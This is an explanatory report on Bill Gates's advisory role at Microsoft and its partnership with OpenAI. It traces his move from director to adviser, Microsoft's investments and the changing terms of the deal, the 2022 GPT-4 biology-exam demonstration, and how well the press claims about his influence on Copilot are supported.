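# Bill Gates's advisory role at Microsoft in the OpenAI partnership

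## What positions has Gates held at Microsoft, and what is the OpenAI partnership?

Bill Gates founded Microsoft with Paul Allen in 1975 and ran it for its first 25 years. He gave up full-time work there in 2008 and left its board in March 2020, but he continued to advise its chief executive, Satya Nadella, while Microsoft invested heavily in OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT. The OpenAI partnership consists of those investments, which began in 2019, and the accompanying agreements on computing and on use of OpenAI's models. Microsoft has announced the partnership's terms in some detail but has said very little about what Gates's advice consists of, so his part in the company's AI strategy is known mostly from testimony and press reports.

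The partnership mainly gives Microsoft the use of OpenAI's large language models, including the GPT models. A large language model is an AI system trained to predict which words are likely to come next in a passage. Training on a vast quantity of writing adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions are good. The model can then answer questions, write and program, since each of these can be treated as continuing a text. Microsoft first built its Copilot AI assistants, including those in Word and Excel, on OpenAI's models.

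### From chief executive to adviser

Steve Ballmer replaced Gates as chief executive in January 2000, and Gates stayed on as chairman. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) described him as gradually scaling back his involvement from then on. He gave up day-to-day work on June 27, 2008, to spend more time at his foundation, and stepped down as chairman on February 4, 2014, the day Satya Nadella became chief executive. Gates remained a director and became a technology adviser, counselling Nadella on products and technology without formal decision-making power.

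Gates was both a director and an adviser for six years. He gave up the directorship on March 13, 2020. The company's announcement, Microsoft (2020), said he would continue as technology adviser to Nadella "and other leaders in the company", which gave him a recognised line to people below the chief executive. Nadella added that Microsoft would continue to benefit from Gates's "ongoing technical passion and advice".

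Gates wrote on LinkedIn that leaving the board "in no way means stepping away from the company", in a post quoted in part in PC Gamer's *Bill Gates is stepping down from Microsoft's board*. He expected to stay engaged with Nadella and the technical leadership and "to help shape the vision". He said he was leaving for philanthropic work on global health, education and climate change, and he left the board of Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway on the same day. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Microsoft's directors, while investigating his past relationship with an employee, had decided he should leave. Gates's spokeswoman denied that the matter had anything to do with his departure.

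Some 2020 coverage is unreliable on basic facts. In *Bill Gates cuts formal ties with Microsoft*, Vanian (2020) wrote in Fortune that Gates was "severing all official ties" with the company, which is hard to reconcile with the adviser's title that Microsoft confirmed in its own press release. Vanian also wrote that Gates stepped down as chief executive in 2008, but he did so in 2000. Still, Vanian had a point, because Microsoft attached no hours, pay or end date to the adviser's title, and such a title is a much weaker tie than a board seat.

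### What a director can do that an adviser cannot

As a director, Gates had one of thirteen votes on Microsoft's board, since twelve directors remained when he left. The board hires the chief executive, sets their pay and can dismiss them. It also makes large financial decisions. Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2026 records that the board authorised $60 billion of share repurchases in September 2024 and declared $27 billion of dividends during the reporting year.

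Directors also have legal duties under the law of Washington State, where Microsoft is incorporated. They must act in good faith, with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, and in what they reasonably believe to be the company's best interests. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf if a director breaches these duties. An adviser's duties depend on his contract, if he has one.

Section 16 of the US Securities Exchange Act requires directors, senior officers and anyone who owns more than a tenth of a company's stock to report their trades in its shares, usually within two business days. Microsoft must also disclose when a director adopts an advance plan for trading its shares. Gates owned far less than a tenth of Microsoft by 2020, so his duty to report trades ended once he had left the board and any short reporting period that can follow a departure had passed. The ban on trading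 with inside information still covers an adviser who learns company secrets, but the public no longer has a running record of his trades.

An adviser can still be useful or influential. He can review a product before its release and tell the engineers what is wrong with it. He can also talk to executives when they are willing, and recommend people to hire or companies to back. The people with authority decide whether to act on his advice, and at Microsoft that is mostly Nadella, who has also chaired the board since 2021.

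Gates's departure from the board in 2020 does not by itself show that he lost influence. A board meets a few times a year and mostly considers proposals that management has already shaped. An adviser whom the chief executive trusts may hear of the same proposals months earlier, when they are easier to change. But a company may also consult an adviser only out of courtesy. Gates's formal position is compatible with either, so later reports that he was still shaping strategy depend on their own evidence.

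### The investments of 2019 to 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. Training large models needed far more computing power than donations could buy, so in 2019 it set up a profit-making arm that could take investors' money. Microsoft became its most important investor, putting in $1 billion on July 22, 2019. In return, OpenAI (2019) announced, Microsoft became its exclusive cloud provider, so OpenAI would rent its computing power from Azure, Microsoft's network of data centres. The two companies would also design new supercomputers together. Microsoft (2019) said the purpose was to deliver on "the promise of artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

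The partnership gave OpenAI the cash and computing power it needed. In return, Microsoft gained a demanding customer it needed for Azure, whose spending on computing came back to Microsoft as revenue, and an early claim on commercial use of OpenAI's results. Gates had doubts about the investment and was still a Microsoft director at the time.

Gates was no longer a Microsoft director when the company made its larger investments in OpenAI. Microsoft invested again in 2021, and in January 2023 it announced a third round, which it described only as a multibillion-dollar investment over several years. Press reports put that round at $10 billion. The Polish technology site CentrumXP later reported, from Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2026, that the company had committed $13 billion in total and had paid over $11.9 billion of it.

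OpenAI's models reached Microsoft's customers in stages:

- GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code to programmers, came first, as a preview in 2021.
- In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The software runs a web search, passes the results to an OpenAI model along with the user's question, and the model writes an answer from them. Microsoft later renamed this chatbot Copilot.
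- Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for Word, Excel and other office programs, followed in March 2023 and went on general sale to large companies that November. It works in much the same way, except that the material it fetches comes from the user's own documents, emails and meetings.

Microsoft uses the name Copilot for quite different products. In its 2026 annual report, it groups Microsoft 365 Copilot with its office software and the consumer Copilot with Bing, under search advertising. On Microsoft's October 2025 earnings call, Nadella spoke of a "family of Copilots" in fields including coding, security, science and health. These products no longer all depend on OpenAI, since Microsoft began offering models from OpenAI's rival Anthropic in Microsoft 365 Copilot in September 2025. A claim that someone influenced "Copilot" therefore needs to specify which product they influenced and when.

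### The restructuring of 2025 and the terms now in force

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The change required a new agreement with Microsoft. Microsoft (2025) reported that it held roughly 27% of the new company, a stake it valued at about $135 billion, which implies a value of $500 billion for OpenAI as a whole. The percentage is on an "as-converted diluted basis", meaning it counts all securities that could become shares as if they already had. Without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, the figure would have been 32.5%. Nadella told investors the next day that Microsoft had made roughly ten times its money, which is consistent with a $135 billion stake and a $13 billion commitment, though the gain is unrealized.

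Under the agreement, Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing business, which was all that remained of the 2019 exclusivity, and OpenAI contracted to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. Several terms still depended on the arrival of AGI, and the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved it.

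That settlement lasted six months. OpenAI had already agreed in the summer of 2025 to run services on Google's cloud. In February 2026, Amazon's cloud business became the exclusive outside distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents, and Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but did not sue. On April 27, 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement again, and Microsoft (2026) sets out the current terms.

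| | October 2025 | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Runs to 2032; exclusive until AGI | Runs to 2032; not exclusive |
| Where OpenAI may sell | Access for outside developers' software on Azure only, until AGI; other products on any cloud | Everything on any cloud, though new products normally reach Azure first |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until the panel verifies AGI | The same percentage through 2030, up to a fixed total |
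| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | None |

Microsoft has not published the percentage in the third row or the size of the cap. heise online's *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen their billion-dollar partnership* puts Microsoft's share at 20% of OpenAI's revenue. The payments no longer depend on whether OpenAI reaches AGI. Under the 2025 terms, they would have ended once the panel found that it had, so Microsoft stood to lose income if OpenAI reached its goal early.

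Microsoft's current stake in OpenAI is less certain than its rights. CentrumXP, working from the 2026 annual report, puts it at 27%, worth $135 billion. These figures match those of October 2025 and may have been carried forward. OpenAI has since agreed to take a great deal of new money, which would dilute existing investors. For late 2026, the most one can safely say is that Microsoft held about 27% when its stake was last reported.

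Little of that $135 billion appears in Microsoft's accounts, because the company uses the equity method. Under this method, an investor with a large minority stake records its share of the other firm's profits and losses, not the stake's market value. OpenAI loses money, so the investment reduced Microsoft's earnings by $1.5 billion in the year to June 2024 and $4.8 billion in the next. The year to June 2026 brought a net gain of $6.5 billion, but most of it was an accounting effect of the restructuring. When others pay a high price for new shares, an existing holder's percentage falls, but its share of the company's assets can still grow because the total is much larger. At the end of that year, Microsoft valued all its equity-method investments at a total of $12 billion on its books.

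For now Microsoft earns far more from selling to OpenAI than from owning part of it. CentrumXP puts Microsoft's revenue from commercial contracts with OpenAI, including Azure services and the revenue share, at $24.1 billion for the year to June 2026, or about 7% of Microsoft's sales. That proportion rose to about 11% in the three months to September 30, 2026, when Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reported revenue of $10 billion from OpenAI, more than Microsoft took from either Xbox or search and advertising. The profit on these sales is not public. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* earnings release shows that the investment added $207 million to a net income of $36.6 billion over the same three months.

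## What did Gates do with OpenAI before and during 2022?

Gates wrote in *The Age of AI has Begun*, a March 2023 essay, that he had been meeting OpenAI's team since 2016 and "was impressed by their steady progress". The meetings began about three years before Microsoft invested in the company. He has since said that for years he doubted the language models would amount to much.

In June 2015, six months before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman, now its chief executive, emailed Elon Musk a plan for an AI laboratory and proposed five people to govern it: himself, Musk, Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The Verge (2026) lists the email as Exhibit 5 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, among documents released that April. Musk agreed to the plan, but by November Altman was proposing a board of himself, Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, with two outsiders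 to follow. The June email does not show that anyone asked Gates to take part.

### Visits and doubts, 2016 to 2020

Gates described his early visits to OpenAI in *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited*, a 2025 Microsoft Research podcast series hosted by the division's head, Peter Lee. He said he first went "soon after it was created". He saw a small robot arm that was supposed to match human dexterity, programs learning to play the video game Dota, and the language model GPT-2. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019, so the visits spanned several years.

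It is unclear whether Gates visited as a Microsoft director, as Nadella's adviser or out of private curiosity. Microsoft had business with OpenAI at the time. The technology site GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit and found that Altman had negotiated a donation of $50 million in computing from Microsoft in August 2016. A year later Altman asked for far more, to train the Dota programs. Microsoft's cloud executives thought the cost would be ruinous and declined, and OpenAI took the project to Google. Gates was therefore seeing research that Microsoft had supported and then refused to fund, though GeekWire does not connect his visits with either decision.

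Replying on Twitter to a post about the 2023 essay, Musk recalled "the early meetings with Gates" and added, "His understanding of A.I. was limited. Still is." This is poor evidence about what Gates understood, since Musk gave no example and the two men had been criticizing each other for years, as *Elon Musk takes a shot at Bill Gates in ongoing feud* (Pringle, 2023) recounts. The remark better supports Gates's claim that the contact began early, because Musk left OpenAI in 2018 and is hostile to Gates.

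Gates's doubts were about how language models represent knowledge. A person who reads a biology book can use what it says, he told Lee, "not only to pass a test but also to create new medicines". He did not expect that of OpenAI's language models, even when GPT-3 came out in 2020. In an interview with Alex Konrad of Forbes in early 2023, he said he had told OpenAI's founders that the approach would reach a limit without "explicit forms of symbolic logic" and a more explicit representation of knowledge.

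In the kind of system Gates had in mind, programmers store facts as separate statements, such as "mitochondria are parts of cells", and give the machine rules for deriving new ones. Anyone can look up where a given fact is stored. A language model has no such list, and whatever it has learned about biology is spread across billions of numbers. As a young programmer, Gates had written random sentence generators, which filled a template of noun, verb and object from lists of words and occasionally produced something that was funny or nearly made sense. He told Konrad that a language model was "a relative of that".

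### The first billion dollars

In June 2019, a month before Microsoft announced its first investment in OpenAI, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed Nadella and Gates. Scott had been comparing Microsoft's capacity to train large models with Google's, and wrote that he "got very, very worried". *Are Microsoft and OpenAI becoming full-on frenemies?* (Goldman, 2024) quotes his conclusion: "We are multiple years behind the competition in terms of machine learning scale." Nadella forwarded the email to the chief financial officer, Amy Hood, calling it a "very good email that explains why I want us to do this".

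The email became public in 2024 through the US government's antitrust case against Google, and it is the best available document on Gates's part in the decision. Scott sent his argument directly to Gates as well as to the chief executive. It is not known whether Gates replied.

Gates's opinion of the deal is known only from Nadella, who has described it twice. In a deposition (sworn testimony taken before a trial) for Musk's lawsuit, Nadella said that Gates was clear in "wanting us to just do our own", meaning that Microsoft should build up its own AI and not bet so heavily on another organisation. Nadella gave the better-known account in an interview with the YouTube channel TBPN, which Fortune first reported in October 2025. He recalled that OpenAI was then a non-profit and that Gates had said, "Yeah, you're going to burn this billion dollars." *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says Bill Gates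 told him his big bet* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives the full remark, which Nadella began with "I think".

The deposition deserves more weight, because Nadella gave it under oath and without that hedge. The two objections are different but compatible, since someone who expected to lose the money would naturally prefer to spend it within Microsoft. But both depend on Nadella's memory, and the story makes him look good, because the investment had paid off many times over by the time of the TBPN interview. LexBlog's *Bill Gates Sees AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT as Important as PC's*, a 2023 blog post, had already described Gates as a sceptic when Microsoft first considered a partnership. Gates himself told Altman in a podcast that he had been "very skeptical" as he watched the work evolve, according to Axios' *Even Bill Gates was surprised by ChatGPT* (2024), though he was talking about the technology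 and not the deal.

Gates's scepticism was common at Microsoft. In internal emails from early 2018, Scott complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs" (the chips used to train AI), and Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, reported seeing no "immediate breakthrough in AGI" when he visited OpenAI. By 2019 Scott had changed his mind. Nadella testified that he and Scott drove the decision to invest because they had come to think OpenAI's language models were more promising than the alternatives.

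The investment was large enough to need the board's approval, and Gates was still a director. Nadella doesn't say in either account how Gates voted. If Nadella's memory is right, Gates argued unsuccessfully against the deal on which Microsoft went on to build its AI strategy. That would be hard to reconcile with later claims that he brokered the partnership.

The exhibits from Musk's lawsuit add little from Gates himself. In the reporting on them, Altman's list names him, Scott's email is addressed to him among others, and Nadella testifies about him. GeekWire cautions that the filings it read were a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims. Musk's lawyers had no particular reason to include Gates's correspondence, so its absence is only weak evidence that he wrote little.

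### The AP Biology challenge

The evidence for 2022, by contrast, consists almost entirely of people's recollections. The earliest from Gates himself is in the Forbes interview, which was in circulation by February 2, 2023, when Mollman (2023) quoted it. By then ChatGPT was famous and Microsoft had announced its third investment.

In mid-2022 Gates challenged OpenAI to train a model to pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American school students take for university credit. The model had to answer questions it had not been specifically trained for. Gates explained in the essay that he chose biology because the exam requires critical thinking and not just "regurgitation of scientific facts". The choice also matched his old objection about the reader of a biology book. He told Konrad he had promised Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that if the model passed, he would accept that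 it could "represent things in a deeply abstract form", beyond mere statistics.

He expected the task to take two or three years. His accounts differ on how enthusiastic he was when he set it. In the essay, he says he issued the challenge because he was "so excited about their work". On his podcast, Unconfuse Me with Bill Gates (2023), he told the educator Sal Khan that he had found the model "kind of an idiot savant" and had refused to pay attention until it could score a 5, the top grade. He thought this would give him three years to work on HIV and malaria. The podcast account is more consistent with everything else he has said about his doubts.

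OpenAI then approached Khan, whose non-profit, Khan Academy, offers free lessons and practice questions online. Khan told Gates that the company was a couple of weeks from finishing the first training of its new model and wanted it to be "really good at AP Biology". OpenAI asked to use his large library of AP Biology questions to "either evaluate or train" the model. In return, Khan Academy might get early access to it. Khan was doubtful too, until OpenAI showed him the model answering a biology question. He asked it to explain the answer, say why the other options were wrong, and write ten similar questions, and it did all three.

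### The demonstration at Gates's house

Gates says that Altman and Brockman contacted him in late August 2022 to say they had something to show him, and that they came to his house for dinner in early September. About thirty people were there. Benzinga puts the dinner in August and names Altman and Brockman among the guests, attributing the account to "Scott", presumably Kevin Scott of Microsoft. The late-August invitation may explain the difference in dates. In 2025 Gates told Lee that the dinner came "about six months" after the challenge, but the dates he gave earlier, June and September, are only about three months apart.

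OpenAI had brought an early version of GPT-4, the model it released to the public the following March. Gates watched the team ask it 60 multiple-choice questions from the exam, and it got 59 right. It then wrote answers to six open-ended questions. An outside expert, whom Gates does not name, graded the whole test a 5, which Gates equates with an A or A+ in a university course.

The model made one bad mistake, in math. Gates told Lee it had been doing so well that the people in the room "kept thinking, Oh, we must be wrong". They later learned that early models of this type were strangely weak at math.

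After the exam, somebody asked the model a question with no set answer, "What do you say to a father with a sick child?" Gates thought the reply was probably better than most people in the room could have given. He left convinced that he had seen the most important advance in technology since the graphical user interface. The programmer Charles Simonyi had shown him that system of windows and icons in 1980, and it set Microsoft's agenda for the next fifteen years.

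Benzinga also reports that Gates was the first person outside OpenAI to see GPT-4, but this is doubtful because Khan may have seen it earlier. According to an account of Khan's recollections in Inside Higher Ed, Altman and Brockman emailed him in June 2022 and he saw a demonstration in July, though Khan Academy's own slides date its first look at the model to September.

### What the exam could show

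A score of 59 out of 60, with good written answers, is strong evidence that the model could recall biology and apply it to exam questions. Gates had not believed that a system trained only to predict text could do this. The test was also a fair way to change his mind, because he had named the exam and the pass mark in advance.

It is much less certain whether the model's training data included the questions. Old exam papers, marking guides and revision sites are easy to find online, so some may well have been in it. A model trained on a question, or a close variant, may reproduce the answer without being able to work it out. The usual precautions are to search the training data for overlapping passages or to write new questions after training has ended. Gates mentions neither. He had made it a condition that OpenAI should not train for the particular questions, but Khan's phrase "evaluate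 or train" does not make clear how OpenAI used the practice material. Checking the model's progress with it would have been harmless, while training on it would have been closer to coaching. Human candidates are coached too, but they cannot memorise a whole library of questions.

OpenAI also ran the demonstration itself, and it had a financial reason to prepare carefully for an evening with Microsoft's co-founder. According to GeekWire, talks over Microsoft's $10 billion investment began that same summer.

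A less famous episode is better evidence than the exam that the model was not just repeating memorised answers. Sébastien Bubeck, then a Microsoft researcher, had spent a year trying to prove mathematically that models of this type could never reason. He brought his results to a meeting with Gates and Lee, including an example of something he was sure no language model could do. Gates said that OpenAI had recently been at his house with a new model and suggested trying the example on it. The model "solved it on the spot", Bubeck recalled on Lee's podcast. OpenAI could hardly have prepared for that example. But Bubeck did not say there what it was, and he was working for OpenAI by the time he told the story.

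Around the same time, Lee tested the model on the US medical licensing exam and sent Gates his report, which was a couple of hundred pages long. Bubeck has since argued that the exam is a great test of people but not of AI, because its questions are not the right ones for judging whether a system is ready to diagnose patients. The same is largely true of AP Biology. An exam can sample what a student knows because examiners can assume a lot about how people learn, but a model may fail where no student would, as the mathematical error at the dinner suggested.

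Passing the exam did not prove what Gates had said it would, that the model held knowledge in a deeply abstract form, because very different internal processes can produce the same answers. He seems to accept this, since in 2025 he was still calling it "a bit weird" that the method worked when nobody understood how the model encoded what it knew. The exam also did not test the other half of his original standard, using the knowledge to create new medicines. A few months after the dinner, he told Konrad that AI was "not anywhere close to doing scientific invention", though it might get there in five or ten years.

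## How much influence has Gates had on Microsoft's AI strategy and Copilot?

Business Insider reported in late April 2024 that Gates was still shaping Microsoft's AI strategy, four years after he left the board. The article relied largely on unnamed current and former Microsoft executives, and it is the source of most of the stronger claims about his influence. Karaahmetovic (2024) summarised it for Investing.com on April 29, so it came out that day or just before. People sometimes date it to 2023, perhaps because it covers Microsoft's AI launches of that year.

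Press reports from early 2023 described a more modest role, based on Gates's own account. He told Konrad that he spent "maybe 10%" of his time discussing plans with Microsoft's product groups, and Mollman repeated the figure in Fortune on February 2. Executives quoted by Business Insider said he had far more influence. According to Quartz, one of them said that Nadella and his senior team "lean on Gates very significantly" and ask his opinion before every major change. Other insiders said that colleagues treated his advice as gospel, according to Windows Central's *Bill Gates continues to 'backstage' manage Microsoft despite official departure*.

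The article made seven main claims, and the outside support for them varies a great deal.

| Business Insider's claim | Best evidence apart from its unnamed sources |
|---|---|
| Gates advises Nadella and the senior team on AI strategy | Gates's own statements; a 2019 email to him from Kevin Scott |
| He reviews products with senior executives | Gates's own statements in 2023 and 2025 |
| He helps to recruit and keep executives | None |
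| He wrote a memo on using GPT-4 after the 2022 demonstration | None for the memo; named witnesses for the demonstration |
| He was crucial to the new Bing and foresaw Copilot | None for Bing; his published writing on AI agents |
| He brokered the OpenAI partnership | None, and Nadella's sworn testimony points the other way |
| He and Sam Altman are good friends | Gates says he knows Altman well |

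Microsoft rejected the article's overall account. Laptop Mag's *Bill Gates isn't the conductor driving the Microsoft AI train* quotes Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw as saying that portraying Gates as "pulling strings" was "fundamentally inaccurate and at odds with reality". Shaw was denying that Gates controlled the company, which doesn't rule out Gates giving it a good deal of advice.

Davis (2025), in *‘I Love Doing Product Reviews’*, quotes a second, stronger denial that a company spokesperson gave Business Insider: "Bill is not at Microsoft and not involved here." If "here" meant Microsoft's products in general, Gates contradicted the statement nine months later when he described his product reviews to the Wall Street Journal, but the word may have referred to something narrower.

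Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts. Women at Microsoft had complained about Gates's conduct towards them, and Nadella had kept a public distance from him since those complaints became news in 2021. A chief executive also loses authority if people think a predecessor is giving the orders. The unnamed executives may have enjoyed telling a reporter that the public story was wrong. Few of them can have heard Gates and Nadella talk in private, so some of their claims about those conversations were probably second-hand.

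### What Gates says he does

When Nadella became chief executive in 2014, he asked Gates to give Microsoft 30% of his time, according to Windows Central. Gates put the figure at 10% in early 2023 and "maybe 15%" in January 2025. Both of his figures are offhand guesses, so they may not reflect a real increase. Even the lower one would be five hours of a fifty-hour week, which is too much for a purely ceremonial role.

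Gates spends most of that time on product reviews, in which a team presents what it is building and he questions it. In the January interview, Gates said that he loved these reviews and that Nadella "brings me in" for them, adding that the two had a "very close relationship". Around the same time, he told GeekWire that he brainstormed with the product groups on subjects such as AI for writing software and discovering drugs, to try to make sure "that Microsoft is in the lead".

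Business Insider named four executives whom Gates met regularly, and Windows Report's *Report suggests Bill Gates remains at the helm of affairs at Microsoft* lists them as Charles Lamanna, Jaime Teevan, Jeff Teper and Charlie Bell. Lamanna ran Microsoft's business applications, Teper ran Teams and SharePoint, and Bell was head of security. Teevan was the chief scientist, though Quartz mistakenly gives Lamanna that title. Microsoft was adding Copilot features to all of these products, so the meetings would have given Gates many chances to comment on them. Gates has confirmed that the reviews took place, but he does not confirm the executives' names in these interviews.

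In March 2025 Gates made the role sound smaller, telling Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, that he got to "play a very bit role of doing product reviews, learning about AI", as Pringle (2025) reports in *Bill Gates says Satya Nadella was ‘almost’ passed over for Microsoft CEO*. He was being gracious to his hosts, and 15% of his working life is more than a bit part. But "learning about AI" can be taken literally. Gates told both Konrad and the Wall Street Journal that the reviews kept him up to date, and he told Konrad that this helped his foundation's work on health, education and farming. So the meetings that executives remember as reviews by Gates may have been partly briefings for him.

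These statements establish that Gates was still advising Microsoft in the spring of 2025. They cannot settle whether he has continued through 2026.

Microsoft also trusted Gates with confidential information. In the autumn of 2022, before the public knew about GPT-4, Peter Lee of Microsoft Research could choose only a small number of researchers to study it. Lee has recalled of his report on the medical licensing exam that "there weren't too many people I could share it with", but Gates was one of them, more than two years after he had left the board.

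His dealings with OpenAI were similar. He told Konrad that he knew Altman well and had also got to know Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and that they had been "great about demoing their stuff". He called the chance to give OpenAI feedback in the summer of 2022 "a huge win". By the time of the interview, he had also seen more recent work than the public had.

The claim that Altman and Gates are "good friends" goes a little beyond this. Quartz attributes it to an unnamed person familiar with the matter, who also said that OpenAI takes Gates's opinion seriously. Windows Report attributes the same words to a spokeswoman, Kayla Wood, which would make them an official statement, but this looks like a misreading of the original article.

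No summary of the article names anyone whom Gates recruited or persuaded to stay. The only appointment in which he is on record as taking a side is Nadella's. Gates told GeekWire that he and Steve Ballmer had both said to the board, "we think Satya's the one", and he told Smith that the selection process "almost made the wrong decision". Supporting Nadella may be the most consequential thing Gates did for Microsoft's AI strategy, since Nadella later bet on OpenAI. But Gates was chairman at the time, and the board was not choosing a chief executive in 2014 for his views on language models.

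### Did Gates broker the partnership?

Quartz makes the strongest version of this claim, reporting that executives said Gates was responsible for brokering the partnership and had been courting OpenAI and Altman since 2016. Other outlets interpreted the same article differently. Windows Central credits Kevin Scott with brokering the deal in 2018 and gives Gates an important supporting role. Karaahmetovic also says Gates helped the partnership along, but traces the relationship to a meeting with Altman that Scott arranged.

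Documents from Musk's lawsuit show that the leaders of Microsoft and OpenAI were in direct contact for years before Microsoft invested, so they had little need for a broker to introduce them. On December 12, 2015, hours after OpenAI announced its founding, Nadella wrote to his team, "Did we get called to participate?" GeekWire found that he had approached Altman himself by August 2016. That November, the two companies announced a first partnership on cloud computing. In June 2017, Musk called Nadella to ask for much more computing power.

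OpenAI lacked a supporter inside Microsoft with money to spend. In January 2018 Brett Tanzer, a Microsoft executive, told Altman that he was struggling to find internal sponsors for a larger deal. If Gates had been pressing OpenAI's case at this point, there would probably be some sign of it in the emails, but GeekWire's account of them contains none.

Scott became that supporter. In June 2019, he sent Nadella and Gates a four-page email with the subject line "thoughts on OpenAI", according to Fortune (2024). The same month, he and the chief financial officer, Amy Hood, sent the board a confidential memo asking it to approve the $1 billion. Scott warned the directors that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" Google's results. In an appendix quoted by GeekWire, he wrote that without OpenAI the company faced "gaps in experience and talent" in building its own program.

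Nadella has testified that Gates wanted Microsoft to develop its own AI, but the company invested in OpenAI anyway. Gates may have cultivated OpenAI for years and then objected to the price of a deal. If so, he was an early and useful contact, but it would be wrong to say that he brokered the 2019 investment.

Gates had become an enthusiast by the time Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023, but the company was already heading towards the investment before he changed his mind. GeekWire reported that when Nadella gave evidence at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Musk's lawyer produced an email that Nadella had written in April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest the $10 billion. At that point Gates had not yet set OpenAI the biology exam that GPT-4 later passed. His change of mind may have made the final decision more comfortable.

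### The memos, Bing and Copilot

Business Insider described two memos. Gates sent the first to Nadella and other executives in 2017, predicting that people would come to use computers through AI agents, programs that carry out whole tasks for them. Karaahmetovic reports that many at Microsoft thought this too futuristic after the company's embarrassments with Clippy, the animated paper clip that offered help in Office, and Tay, a chatbot that turned racist on Twitter. One executive said in 2024 that Copilot "now sounds exactly like what he wrote".

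The passage the press quotes from this memo is doubtful evidence of what Gates wrote in 2017. It predicts that agents will "upend the software industry" and bring the biggest revolution in computing since people moved from typing commands to tapping icons. Gates published the same sentences in November 2023 in a blog essay, *AI is about to completely change how you use computers*. He may have reused his old memo, or somebody may have illustrated the memo with a quotation from the essay. If the quotation came from the essay, its close match with Copilot is less impressive, because Copilot was already on sale when the essay appeared.

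Gates had been promoting the idea of software agents since his 1995 book *The Road Ahead*. Laptop Mag argues from this that he set Microsoft's course long ago and so isn't steering it now. This is partly plausible, since executives who built their careers at Gates's company would have known his ideas well. But Apple, Amazon and Google also built digital assistants, and they did so without a memo from Gates. His long-standing interest in agents also cannot explain Microsoft's most important choice, to rely on OpenAI's models. Copilot in 2024 wasn't quite what he had imagined, either. In the 2025 interview with GeekWire, he gave the example of an agent that could plan a family's tour of colleges by searching websites and checking the calendar, and he described such software as only then arriving.

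The more important memo is the second, which Gates reportedly wrote to Microsoft's leaders after the 2022 demonstration at his house, about how the company should use GPT-4. One former executive called it simply "the memo", according to Neowin's *Bill Gates is reportedly still very involved at Microsoft*. Gates suggested having the model read and summarise people's email, among other uses, and argued that the model could at last make personal agents possible. Nadella then told his teams at a meeting to build AI into products across the company, including Microsoft 365 and its security software.

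If the memo had this effect, it would be the best example of Gates changing what Microsoft did. The timing is suggestive, and Microsoft 365 Copilot, announced the following March, summarises email. But the memo is not public, and only unnamed people have described it.

A simpler explanation for Nadella's instructions is that he had seen the demonstration himself. Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud and AI business, described the dinner in Axios' *Microsoft executive VP bets big on AI* (2025). He said that he, Gates, Nadella and Rajesh Jha, whose division made Word and Excel, took turns trying to stump the model. Guthrie asked for its views on various world leaders and thought the answers deserved an A on an undergraduate history exam. He remembered that it was Gates who asked it to speak to the parents of a sick child, and called the reply "the wild moment for Bill and the room".

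The three men best placed to put GPT-4 into Microsoft's products therefore saw it on the same evening as Gates. His memo may have helped them decide what to build first, but they hardly needed it to see that the model was important. GitHub Copilot, the first Copilot, had come out the year before, while Gates was still a sceptic, so he can't have inspired it, though he may have helped to shape later ones.

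The weakest claim is the one about Bing. Karaahmetovic writes that Gates's involvement was "crucial" to the search engine's relaunch in early 2023, but doesn't say what he did. Gates may have reviewed the product, as he reviewed others. He mentioned search to Konrad at about that time, but only as one of many things people were trying to do with ChatGPT.

### Advice, persuasion and decisions

There is good evidence from Gates, Lee and Scott's email that Microsoft's leaders consult Gates often and tell him things that few outsiders hear. It is much harder to show that he has persuaded them of anything. Neither the reporting on the court documents nor the summaries of Business Insider's article include a named witness who describes a decision that Microsoft made, dropped or changed because of him. He has had no power to make decisions since he gave up his vote on the board. Business Insider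 exaggerated, on this evidence, when it called him "the man behind the curtain".

Scott and Nadella asked for Gates's opinion in 2019 and then overruled it. This is a strong argument against the insiders' claim that colleagues treated his word as gospel. The executive who said that the leadership sought his opinion on every major change may still have been right, since they did consult him.

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for five days in November 2023, Microsoft offered to hire him and his staff, at a cost Nadella later put at about $25 billion. Nadella, Scott and Smith also exchanged messages with Altman about who should sit on OpenAI's new board. Gates takes no part in the messages GeekWire describes. Nadella did suggest Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation who later joined OpenAI's board, but GeekWire's report of the testimony does not trace the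 idea to Gates. Gates could have spoken to Nadella by telephone, so his absence from the messages proves little, though it counts somewhat against the idea that Microsoft makes no large move without him.

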